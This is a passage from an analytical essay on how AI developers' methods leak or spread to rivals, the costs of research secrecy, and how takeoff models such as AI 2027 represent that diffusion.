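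A steady supply of stolen material creates another problem, because most of what a developer writes down is of little use to anyone else. Suppose a thief obtains 100 experimental ideas, of which five work on large models, and needs a week on 1,000 chips to test each one properly. Testing them all would occupy those chips for nearly two years. Smaller tests would take less computing time, but some methods that help a small model don't help a large one. The results of the developer's experiments would save the thief far more time, because they show which ideas worked.

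Even those results may be out of date, since a developer can replace a method with a better one and leave the old report on its servers. Someone who still works there would know which methods the developer currently uses. This is another reason to take human sources seriously, and the experts' feasibility ratings don't capture it.

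## How can spillovers between AI developers be measured, and how much stays private?

Companies rarely announce that they have learned a method from a rival, whether by theft or from a published paper. To measure spillovers, researchers therefore look for evidence in citations between papers, citations between patents, and people's job histories. A newer approach instead compares finished models to estimate how much of their performance comes from methods that every developer has and how much comes from methods that only one has.

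### Citations between papers

When a researcher at one company cites a paper from another, she has probably read it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 1.8 million citations from 49,800 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and sorted the papers by the funders their authors thanked. Industry-funded papers cited other industry-funded papers about 2 percentage points more than the average across all types of funding. Publicly funded and unfunded papers cited their own groups at rates even further above average, so companies' researchers were not unusually closed to outside work.

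This evidence misses many of the developers that matter most. OpenAI and some other companies publish mainly on their own websites, as Gnewuch and Ruas point out. The industry-funded share of conference papers fell from 11 per cent in 2020 to 9 per cent in 2022, perhaps because companies were turning to quicker ways of publishing. Citations can mislead even when the records are complete, because a researcher can cite a method she has never used and a company can use a rival's method without writing a paper about it.

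### Citations between patents

Economists have used patent citations to trace ideas for longer. The standard method comes from Jaffe, Trajtenberg and Henderson (1993), in *Geographic Localization of Knowledge Spillovers as Evidenced by Patent Citations*, who wanted to know whether ideas spread more easily over short distances. It would not have been enough to show that inventors in Detroit often cite patents from Detroit, because so much research on cars happens there anyway. They therefore compared the citations with a control frequency, which reflects where related research was already concentrated:

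local spillover = share of citing patents from the same place − share expected from the location of related research

Jaffe and colleagues found that patents cite inventions from the same country, state or metropolitan area more often than the concentration of research in the field would predict. Suppose 15 per cent of the patents that cite a Detroit invention also come from Detroit, when the concentration of car research would lead us to expect 10 per cent. The extra five points are evidence that knowledge spread locally. The excess they found was particularly clear within metropolitan areas and faded over time.

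An inventor may never have heard of the patents that her patent cites. According to *Patent citations as a measure of knowledge flows*, patent examiners add two-thirds of the citations on the average American patent, and all of them on 40 per cent of patents. Lawyers add others. *Beyond the front page* (Verluise, Cristelli and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the citations inside a patent's description, which the inventor usually helps to write. The paper collects 49.5 million of these, about three-quarters of which never appear in the list on the front page. Judging by a survey of patent attorneys, a citation in the description is 19 to 44 per cent more likely to come from the inventor than a front-page citation supplied by the applicant.

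Better patent citations would still reveal little about AI developers' secrets, because a company that wants to keep a training method private has good reason not to patent it.

### Hiring records

Job histories at least cover the people who know unpublished methods. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow AI staff between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of companies by hiring received 73 per cent of the people who moved in 2022, up from 56 per cent in 2010. But in the United States, about 27 per cent of the companies most central to AI hiring lost that position each year, compared with under 10 per cent of those most central to hiring other kinds of worker.

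These figures show where people went but not what they taught their new colleagues. Companies that became more central to AI hiring were worth more the following year, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that good business prospects may attract both staff and investors. The study also excludes private companies, so it would not count a researcher's move from OpenAI to Anthropic. It stops at 2022 because the database covers later moves less well.

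*Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps connections between frontier developers. OpenAI is both the origin and the destination of more moves than any other organisation. The map also includes investments and research collaborations, but it does not estimate how much knowledge anyone carried.

Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, did try to estimate what companies gain by hiring each other's AI staff. They searched about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 for job titles and descriptions that mentioned AI skills. They then studied 3,502 public companies, 2,189 of which had hired AI staff from elsewhere. For each company they calculated an "AI pool", which measures how much AI work its recruits' former employers did:

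AI pool = sum, over all former employers, of (AI staff as a share of that employer's workforce × share of the company's AI recruits who came from it)

If a bank gets half its AI recruits from a company where 2 per cent of the staff work on AI, and half from one where 0.4 per cent do, its pool is the average, 1.2 per cent. Wang and colleagues tested whether companies with larger pools sold more than others in their industry with the same capital, materials and staff. They sold slightly more. Doubling the pool was associated with about 0.35 per cent more sales, or about 0.14 per cent more after the researchers accounted for the hiring of other computing staff.

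One study describes AI spillovers as two to three times as large as those from ordinary information technology, after adjusting for the small number of AI staff, who made up 0.2 per cent of the workforce. Without that adjustment, the AI effect was smaller.

Well-run companies may both recruit from AI-heavy employers and sell more for other reasons. To reduce this problem, the researchers used differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete clauses, and again found a positive effect. But we cannot tell from sales whether a recruit brought a secret method or was simply good at her job. The study also mainly covers companies that use AI rather than develop frontier models. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are private, they can appear in it only as recruits' former employers.

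### Comparing finished models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for private know-how in the models that developers release. If two companies train models with the same amount of computation and one model is consistently better, that company must be doing something the other is not. The researchers collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They estimated each model's training compute with a common rule of thumb:

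training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of word fragments in the training text

They then fitted a regression, which estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, because scores cannot keep rising in a straight line as they approach 100 per cent. The estimate of b was 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

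The other effects can be converted into equivalent amounts of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect ÷ b)

The effect for the last period was 0.69, which means that a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a score from the last period.

| Term | How the researchers read it | Main estimate | What else it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The benefit of a larger training run | 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier | Methods that help large models more than small ones |
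| Period | Progress in methods that all developers shared | 7.5-fold between the first and last periods | Private improvements that happened at a similar pace everywhere |
| Developer | One company's lasting private advantage | Up to about 61-fold over small developers | Better data, and help from larger models |
| Remainder | Differences between models from the same developer | 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles | A developer's newest private methods |

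The midpoints of the first and last periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the threefold rate RAND uses.

The frontier estimate compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. After an adjustment for guessing, Llama 2 scored 30 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored 85, an improvement of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues estimate that a roughly 5,000-fold increase in compute added 2.9, more than the whole improvement, while shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3. They subtract 1.3 because GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than OpenAI's other models did. They estimate that compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's.

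Methods mattered much more for small models. Among the ten major developers in the study, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, and private and shared methods contributed about equally to the drop. The researchers conclude that private methods do more to improve small models than to advance the frontier.

### What the 61-fold advantage includes

The 61-fold figure compares Nvidia with small developers, not with other leading companies. Microsoft's advantage was almost as large, and DeepSeek's was only 2.3-fold. The estimates convert to about 10-fold for OpenAI, 9-fold for Anthropic and 13-fold for xAI.

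If these estimates were accurate, the leading American developers would have had similar methods. A lead of 13 to 9 equals less than five months of progress if methods improve threefold a year. But the estimates for all three companies, and for DeepSeek, are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. With a conventional 95 per cent margin, OpenAI's factor could be anywhere from 0.2 to about 500. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how much one frontier developer knows that another does not.

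Nvidia's and Microsoft's large advantages also reflect more than method. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets and teacher models among the possible causes. Nvidia made Minitron, the small model in their efficiency comparison, by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger one's outputs. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by other models. The formula counts only the computation used to train the small model itself, so the larger model's contribution looks like an unusually efficient method. A rival that learned Nvidia's method would still need a large model to start from.

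### How reliable are the compute figures?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training compute, so the researchers relied on outside estimates for 16 models, including GPT-4.5. They repeated the analysis without those models and report that compute was still the main cause of progress at the frontier. The best recent model in the remaining set is DeepSeek's V3, with a score of 73 per cent.

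That check also has problems. The improvement from Llama 2 to V3 is about 1.8 in log-odds, but the paper gives it as 2.5, the same figure as for GPT-4.5. The contributions the paper lists add up to only 1.2.

The paper also seems to overstate V3's compute. Its figure is about what the formula gives for all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and uses only about 37 billion of them for each word fragment. Counting only those makes V3's training compute 18 times smaller, or about four times Llama 2's. With the paper's value of b, a fourfold increase in compute would explain only about a quarter of the improvement, and better methods and data would explain most of the rest. The quarter is a rough estimate, because correcting the count for every mixture-of-experts model would also change b. But the way the paper counts parameters probably explains part of DeepSeek's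 low estimated efficiency.

The 809 models also provide less independent evidence than 809 unrelated models would. Only 122 come from the ten major developers. Many of the others were adapted from the same 211 base models, and when the researchers did not know how much text an adapted version was trained on, they used the figure for its base model.

### Shared progress without sharing

The period term can't show how developers came to make the same progress, because published papers, leaks and independent rediscovery all raise it. It would rise even if nothing spread. If five developers each found their own improvements, told nobody, and all became three times as efficient in a year, the regression would count the threefold gain as shared progress.

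When Mertens and colleagues restricted the sample to major developers, the shared gain fell from 7.5-fold to about 2.2-fold, and they could not rule out that there was no gain. In the full sample, nearly all of the gain had appeared by the middle period, which ended in June 2024. Small developers may have been adopting methods that the large companies already used. If so, the ideas that spread were mostly older ones, and the gain would be weak evidence of how quickly one leading developer learns another's newest ideas.

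Those newest ideas are also hard to find in the developer term, because it gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period. If OpenAI had a valuable secret for six months, the secret would improve a few of its models and then stop being an advantage. Most of the effect would end up in the remainder, along with lucky training runs and models built for special purposes. The remainder accounts for 47 per cent of the differences in performance across all 809 models, more than compute does. On a mathematics test, its spread was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Some of that could be private know-how, but we can't tell how much from the regression.

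The sample also excludes ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because the researchers had no data on the extra computation they use when answering. When these models were added, frontier progress appeared less dependent on compute, although compute remained the largest factor. The sample therefore omits what was probably the most valuable private insight of the period. It also omits everything released since March 2025.

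### Why a small private share is hard to interpret

The developer term would be close to zero in two very different hypothetical industries where the developer with the most compute always has the best model. In the first, new methods make training ten times as efficient every year, but every developer learns each one within a month, so a company gains almost nothing from making a discovery itself. In the second, companies keep their discoveries to themselves but gain little from them because methods hardly improve.

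The period term should be large in the first industry and small in the second. The actual 7.5-fold gain for all developers suggests that methods matter and spread, but the gain among major developers was too uncertain to show whether the same is true at the frontier.

The regression may also attribute some of the value of new methods to compute. It assumes that a new method multiplies compute by the same amount in models of every size, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. A method like that would make large training runs more productive, and the regression would count part of the benefit as an effect of compute. Mertens and colleagues looked for signs of this by letting b change over time. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to about 0.80 in the last, but the increase was too uncertain to count as evidence either way.

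They argue that the large differences between developers mean technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. That is a reasonable conclusion about small developers, which got much less from their compute than Microsoft or Nvidia did, but it does not follow for OpenAI and its closest rivals.

The private share also depends on how fast compute is growing. Suppose a developer has a secret that makes its training three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the secret contributes 11 per cent of the combined gain from the secret and added compute if compute grows 5,000-fold over the same period, and 32 per cent if compute grows tenfold. The secret saves the same proportion of computation in both cases.

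## What does secrecy cost the developer that imposes it?

A developer that wants to keep more of its methods private has to restrict what its researchers say, write and read. It can stop publishing and tell its staff not to discuss their work with outsiders, which still lets colleagues learn from each other. It can also compartmentalize, limiting each piece of information to the employees who need it. A leak then reveals less, but a researcher may spend weeks on a problem that a colleague has already solved.

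### A researcher's day at five levels of security

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. A company at any level also follows the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What is new for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary company security, such as a second step when logging in |
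| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Formal compartments with code names and their own confidentiality agreements; no personal devices or USB drives for AI research; a clear desk |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | The most sensitive work runs on networks with no internet connection; the company approves foreign travel, reviews papers and posts, and checks people as they leave |
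| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable governments | Security clearance or its equivalent; work in a single top compartment; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

RAND's researchers illustrate the levels with the example of Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an imaginary company. She needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different mixes of data. At level 1, she opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe. At level 2, she asks her manager, who gets a summary of the part she needs from the other team's leader.

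At level 3, someone inside the other team's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel the company monitors. At level 4, two people have to approve the transfer, and software tracks every document in which Dr Chen uses the summary. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, so her request goes through administrators who aren't allowed to see technical material. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people then supervise its transfer on a storage device.

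If the answer raises another question, Dr Chen has to start again. If each exchange took a week, three would take three weeks, compared with perhaps an afternoon at level 1. The person who writes the summary also has to guess which details matter to her, and she loses the chance to notice something useful in the full recipe that she didn't know to ask about.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect level 3 to restrict daily work noticeably, but no more than defence contractors already accept. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a company operates. At level 5, the company would keep its security rules in force even when they made it harder to repair a failed system. It might also have to limit its most sensitive work to people cleared by one country's government, so a developer with many foreign researchers would lose much of their help.

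The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that the strictest security measures would be disruptive. Some emphasized the disruption and others the need for security, but most accepted that strong security was necessary and would slow research. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's insights was worth the disruption. RAND's researchers don't estimate how much research would slow, so their work can't settle that disagreement.

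Developers also have to start some measures long before they need them. Building and approving the isolated facilities for level 5 can take years, so a developer that waits until AI research suddenly accelerates may be too late to adopt this level of secrecy. A developer that prepares early has to pay for buildings and staff checks that it may never need.

### How far have AI companies gone?

RAND's researchers infer that most leading developers may already have measures like those at levels 1 and 2, but they don't name any company's level. The OpenAI employee forum that a hacker read in early 2023 suggests that internal discussion there was fairly open at the time.

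The restrictions that Google DeepMind reportedly imposed in 2025, including a six-month embargo on some papers, resemble one of the level 4 measures. But they mainly controlled what researchers told outsiders. A company can review every paper and still let its researchers read each other's code, so strict publication rules don't show that it has divided its research into compartments.

Companies may be reluctant to restrict internal access to documents because they want AI tools to search all of them. The software entrepreneur Allen Pike argues this in *The Rise of Transparency* (2026), but his evidence is anecdotal and he sells a meeting tool that benefits from open information.

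### Open discussion at Los Alamos

The American atomic bomb project faced the same choice. David Hawkins wrote in a history of the Los Alamos laboratory, quoted in Los Alamos Science (1983), that early work on the bomb had been "seriously hampered" because the people doing it were in different places. Distance separated them, but dividing a project into compartments for secrecy can separate colleagues in much the same way.

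General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, first wanted the scientists at Los Alamos to be military officers in uniform. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, many of the scientists the laboratory was trying to recruit objected so strongly that he gave up the idea. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that scientists be able to talk freely inside it, and in return accepted tight controls on contact with the outside.

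By June 1943, Oppenheimer had made written material available to anyone who could work more effectively with it. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before speaking. It also started a weekly colloquium on technical work. Groves complained that too many people were hearing about the whole project, and Oppenheimer answered that the meetings were good for morale. They compromised by admitting the scientists but not the technicians.

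Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at two other sites, the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and the Oak Ridge plants in Tennessee. The Department of Energy describes this information as vital to Los Alamos, which was designing bombs around material that other sites were trying to produce. It does not say how much the ban delayed the work.

The historian Stanley Goldberg writes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves considered the scientists' work crucial but only one of many parts of the project, so he may have been readier than Oppenheimer to accept slower discussion among them. Goldberg also notes that the scientists designed and built the bombs almost from scratch in less than three years. The restrictions clearly didn't prevent them from succeeding, but no second laboratory tried the same work with freer communication, so we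 can't tell whether the restrictions delayed them.

Controls on information leaving Los Alamos were much stricter. Residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies until the autumn of 1944, and censors read their private letters. Even so, night patrols found about thirty unsecured documents a week, and Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed information to the Soviet Union without knowing about each other. Stricter compartments might have limited what the two learned about other people's work, but they would still have had the information they needed for their own.

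AI developers would find it harder to impose such rules. In wartime, the army could guard a remote mesa and read everyone's letters. A researcher in San Francisco who dislikes her employer's rules can take what she knows to a competitor, so secrecy that drives people away can cause the leaks it was meant to prevent.

### What wartime patent secrecy did to inventors

During the Second World War, the American patent office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25. It withheld the patents, and inventors who disclosed their work risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the economist Daniel Gross used these orders to measure the effects of secrecy.

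Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so a simple comparison with other patents would have been misleading. Because the government lifted most of the secrecy orders on the same day, 30 November 1945, an application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for less than a year. Gross compared each secret application with non-secret patents from the same year and field, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted.

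For companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from citations in patents that other inventors filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. Gross concludes that the field lost a generation of improvements because of longer secrecy, but that inventors did not permanently forget the secret ideas.

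Two findings suggest that secrecy mostly hurt outsiders. Gross found no such effect when he looked only at companies' citations of their own earlier patents, presumably because a company could keep working on an idea it already knew. He also found no detectable effect for companies doing research for the war effort. These companies could sometimes get permission to share a secret invention for their government work, according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019), a summary of an earlier version of his study. Sharing within a trusted group may have prevented much of the harm, although having the government as a customer may have helped too.

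Companies that received many secrecy orders in a field were less likely to file patents in it afterwards, even in the late 1950s. The effect was strongest for small companies and those without government research contracts. They may have stopped research in the field, or continued it without applying for patents.

One likely reason is that companies couldn't sell what they had invented. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared, but almost none from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions. An AI developer avoids most of this loss because it can sell access to a model without explaining how it trained the model.

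The orders also seem to have worked. New technical words from secret patents became noticeably more common in books only from 1945, when the secrecy ended. But the government could threaten inventors with prison for talking about their own work, while an AI company mostly has to rely on confidentiality agreements and the threat of dismissal.

### Programming contests with hidden solutions

Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, compared open and secret work more directly. They studied 19 programming contests with 45,914 entries, in which people competed for the best solution to a problem that no known program can solve perfectly in a reasonable time. In the early contests, everybody could see the leading solutions and build on them. In later ones, the organisers hid the solutions for the first two days.

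Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see each other's solutions as they did in equally long periods when they couldn't. Progress in the same contests also sped up once the organisers revealed the solutions.

But a count of records doesn't show how large the improvements were. If contestants can copy the best program and change one line, they may set many records by tiny margins. Twenty-three records that each cut the remaining error by 1 per cent reduce it by about 21 per cent in total, while ten that each cut it by 3 per cent reduce it by about 26 per cent. Open contests may therefore have progressed less than 2.3 times as fast.

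The cost also fell unevenly. Yin and Wang explain why with a model in which each solution consists of many parts. A contestant can either start again with an entirely new solution or take the best one available and improve one part at a time. If solutions are secret, only the record holder can improve the best one. The others have to beat it without seeing it. After n attempts, the chance that the next attempt sets a record is roughly proportional to

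- 1 ÷ ln(n) for the record holder
- 1 ÷ n for everyone else

In the model, the record holder's chance of setting a new record falls by about a third between the hundredth and the thousandth attempt, while everyone else's falls by 90 per cent. Yin and Wang checked this against data-science competitions in which contestants kept their solutions private. The record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, and the others' rate fell about as steeply as the model predicts.

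A leading AI developer that stops publishing is in a position similar to the record holder's. Its researchers can still see and improve its best methods, but researchers elsewhere can't. Yin and Wang make this comparison, and they expect closed AI development to produce fewer advances overall while helping whoever is ahead.

Secrecy between teams inside the company, by contrast, puts some of the leader's own researchers in the position of the other contestants. Someone who improves training data without seeing the newest training recipe has to guess what would work well with it. We can't tell from the contests how much this would slow a company down, because contestants mostly competed against each other, while a company can give its researchers summaries and move people between projects.

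### What a leader still needs from others

Even a leader gains from other people's published work. Ben Cottier pointed out that AI research covers so many questions that no developer is likely to find every important insight first, however much it spends. When someone else publishes an insight, the leader gets it sooner than it would have found it alone. Moonshot got the optimizer Muon this way.

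A secretive leader loses little as long as others keep publishing. But suppose it adopts 100 new insights a year, 40 from its own research and 60 from public work. If competitors respond to its secrecy by withholding half of what they used to publish, it gets only 70, even though its own research is as productive as before. Competitors might have withheld this work anyway for commercial reasons, in which case the leader's secrecy wouldn't have caused the loss.

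The leader also loses improvements to its own methods. If it had published a new training method, university researchers might have found its flaws or made it cheaper. Gross's results suggest that such follow-on work declines when inventions remain secret. Rivals would have had access to the same improvements, though, so the improvements would have helped the leader's research more than its lead.

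### When does a longer lag help?

A company can gain time on one rival through secrecy and lose ground to another. Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a month, and one rival copies everything it does six months later. A second rival never copies and makes 0.9 units a month through its own research. Both start six units behind. The leader then adopts strict secrecy, which reduces its own speed to 0.8 and doubles the copier's lag to 12 months. Once the new lag has taken full effect,

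lead over the copier = leader's speed × copier's lag = 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 units

| Months since secrecy began | Lead over the copier | Lead over the independent rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 9.6 | 0 |

The lead over the copier shrinks at first because the copier is still receiving methods from before the restrictions, while the leader is already working more slowly. The copier then has to wait for the first protected insights, and the lead grows to 9.6 units by the end of the year. The independent rival gains 0.1 units on the leader every month and catches up after five years. Without secrecy, the leader would have been 12 units ahead of that rival by then.

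If secrecy doubles a copier's lag, it increases the leader's lead over that copier as long as the leader keeps more than half its speed. The leader has to keep more than 90 per cent of its speed to stay ahead of the independent rival. The 20 per cent slowdown is an assumption, and none of the evidence from Los Alamos, wartime patents or programming contests provides a better figure for an AI company.

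Most real rivals do some of their own research and copy the rest. If 0.2 of the second rival's 0.9 units a month had come from the leader's leaked insights, secrecy that stopped those leaks completely would cut the rival's progress to 0.7 units a month. The leader would then pull ahead even at its reduced speed. A developer deciding how secretive to be therefore needs to know how much of its rivals' progress depends on the leader's work and how much the rules would slow the leader's staff.

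A developer can also slow its research less by protecting only part of it. If strict compartments slow work by 20 per cent but cover a quarter of the company's projects, its overall speed falls only to 0.95, which is still faster than the independent rival. RAND's researchers leave each developer to decide which insights to protect, but warn that guarding a few obvious secrets may not be enough. Researchers may also discuss an idea over lunch before anybody realises how valuable it is.

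The less burdensome restrictions may provide much of the benefit, because the chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know an insight. A company could reduce that number for many projects with the informal rules of level 2, without requiring staff to live next to the office.

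## How do takeoff models and scenarios represent the spread of ideas?

Calculating how far a leading AI developer could pull ahead during a takeoff requires assuming how much of its progress reaches its rivals, and how soon. The simplest assumptions are that rivals get all of it immediately or none of it. Modelers can also assume that rivals get all of it after a fixed delay, or that they close a fixed fraction of the gap each month.

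*Two AI Metrics Diverged* assumes that everyone shares all progress in methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, compares companies that share nothing with companies that publish everything immediately. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that is behind closes part of the gap each month. The scenario AI 2027 has no equation for the spread of ideas. Its Chinese project stays about six months behind the leading American one until it steals a model.

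| Model | How ideas spread | Value | Basis for the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two AI Metrics Diverged* | Everyone gets all progress in methods at once | Any shared rate of progress above zero | A simplification, which the paper acknowledges |
| Gan's three companies, findings private | Nothing spreads | Zero | Assumption |
| Gan's three companies, findings published | Everything spreads at once | Complete | An ideal case for comparison |
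| AI 2027 | A fixed delay, then one large theft | About 6 months until early 2027 | Judgement, with small polls of security specialists |
| Gan's leader and follower | The follower closes part of the gap each month | 10.6 per cent a month | Fitted to two assumed figures for China's lag |

### Sharing everything or nothing

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* compares a developer that spends more on training every year with one that always spends the same. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. After t years,

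leader's effective compute = starting compute × (methods × chips × spending)^t

fixed-budget developer's effective compute = starting compute × (methods × chips)^t

Each term in brackets is a yearly growth factor. Suppose chips and methods together improve fourfold a year and the leader triples its spending each year. After three years, the developer with a fixed budget has 64 times the effective compute it started with, while the leader has 1,728 times (64 × 27) what it started with.

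Whether this gap matters depends on how we measure performance. On a test scored out of 100 per cent, both developers' scores approach the maximum, so the gap eventually disappears. The length of task that a model can complete has no such ceiling, so the leader can stay ahead on it indefinitely. Similarly, in chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a bigger computer no longer helps against people, though it may still help against other computers.

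*Two AI Metrics Diverged* acknowledges that a leader may keep some methods private, but argues that scores on such tests still converge in the long run if some progress is shared. However, if secrecy halved the growth rate of everyone else's effective compute, they would take twice as long to reach any given score, and a takeoff might be over by then. The gap on such a test also usually grows before it shrinks, so the leader could have a large lead during a takeoff even if scores eventually converge.

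Gan's model of three companies includes the effect of sharing findings on the companies' choices as well as on the gap between them. Each company decides how much of its computing power to put into making its AI models more capable. A company that finishes the takeoff sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the prize for all of them. When findings stay private, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5, the companies put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

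If every company published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead by working faster. Each company would also face the full danger created by its own research, because that research would advance everyone's AI systems. In the model, the share of computing power used for research falls to an average of 0.06 per cent, the takeoff lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 per cent.

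The direction of this result is more informative than its size, because Gan assumed the 75 and 50 per cent figures, then chose the value of a head start that would make companies behave that way. In Gan's model, rapid diffusion could slow a whole industry, whereas in a model with fixed research speeds it can only help companies that are behind. Gan notes that a delay before publication would restore part of the incentive to race, but does not calculate how much.

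### Leaks and theft in AI 2027

The scenario's security forecast follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Dean estimates how many OpenBrain employees have access to a substantial share of the past month's most useful secrets, and how many of these employees are passing secrets to China. He also estimates how many times faster each company's own AI systems make its AI research.

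| Date | OpenBrain staff with access | Of these, passing secrets to China | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 1.5 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 | 25 | 10 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 |

OpenBrain protects its algorithmic secrets poorly through 2026. Dean thinks an amateur could get important insights from an American company by paying an office cleaner $5,000. China steals OpenBrain's best model in early 2027, and the American government then helps the company improve its security. By then AI systems do much of the research, so OpenBrain can keep new secrets from most of its staff.

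Dean grades secrecy from one to five. He adapted the levels that RAND had devised for model weights, before RAND's researchers published separate levels for insights. At his highest level, a company has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the most capable governments from taking more than a tenth of the month's most important 10 kilobytes. In his text, OpenBrain reaches this level in 2028, but in his table it does so in December 2027.

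The Chinese company has little reason for secrecy at first, because it is too far behind for its discoveries to help the Americans. After the theft it has more to protect, so it separates its teams, watches its employees closely and moves them to a site cut off from the internet. For part of 2027 it guards its secrets better than OpenBrain does.

The evidence for the number of spies is thin. Dean starts by assuming that half a per cent of employees are spies, which he says roughly matches the Manhattan Project. He also cites a poll of ten people at an online security session in January 2025. On average, they gave a 51 per cent chance that 200 top researchers in an American government project would include at least one spy or coerced person, even after screening, and a 32 per cent chance for a Chinese project. If each of 200 people independently had a half per cent chance of being compromised,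 the probability would be 63 per cent. That is reasonably close to the poll's American figure, but both are guesses about people who haven't been caught.

Dean does not specify how much each secret China receives speeds up its research. In his table, China has 20 sources inside OpenBrain at the end of 2026 but is still about six months behind. AI 2027 attributes much of China's disadvantage to its shortage of computing power. The six-month gap therefore reflects slow diffusion, too few chips and China's own research, so we can't treat it as the time an insight takes to reach a rival.

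The stolen model doesn't keep China close for long either. OpenBrain's speed-up is a third larger than DeepCent's before the theft, a quarter larger soon afterwards, and five times as large by December 2027. American cyberattacks account for part of the final difference. Dean estimates that they reduce DeepCent's speed-up by 40 per cent. Without the attacks, DeepCent's speed-up would be about 333, still only a third of OpenBrain's.

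### The follower equation

*Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much the follower gains from the leader each month. It puts both countries on a capability scale. At 0, AI can automate machine learning engineering, and at 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances in two ways:

follower's speed = speed of its own research + d × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

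Here d is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the gap is 20 units and d is 0.1, the follower gains two units from the leader that month, plus whatever it discovers itself. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to learn from the leader and depends more on its own research.

Suppose for simplicity that the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research are both constant. The gap then changes each month by

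change in gap = leader's speed − follower's own speed − d × gap

The gap stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which gives

steady gap = (leader's speed − follower's own speed) ÷ d

The follower's lag in months is this gap divided by the leader's speed.

Suppose the leader usually makes 1 unit of progress a month, the follower makes 0.5 units on its own, and d is 0.1. The steady gap is (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1, or 5 units, so the follower is five months behind. If the leader then automates its research and moves at 10 units a month, while the follower's own speed and d stay the same, the steady gap becomes (10 − 0.5) ÷ 0.1, or 95 units. At the leader's new speed, that is a lag of 9.5 months.

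The gap has grown 19-fold, while the lag has nearly doubled. In this simplified model, a steady lag can't exceed 1 ÷ d, which is ten months in the example, however fast the leader goes. The leader benefits mainly because each month of its lead now contains ten times as much progress. If methods improve threefold a year at the usual pace, a gap of 95 units is equivalent to having nearly 6,000 times the computing power.

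The gap takes time to reach this size. One year after the leader speeds up, it is 68 units and the lag is 6.8 months. The lag first falls to about two and a half months, because the faster leader soon puts most of the old five-unit gap a short time behind it. A similar effect led Kokotajlo to withdraw his argument about decisive leads.

### What if diffusion speeds up too?

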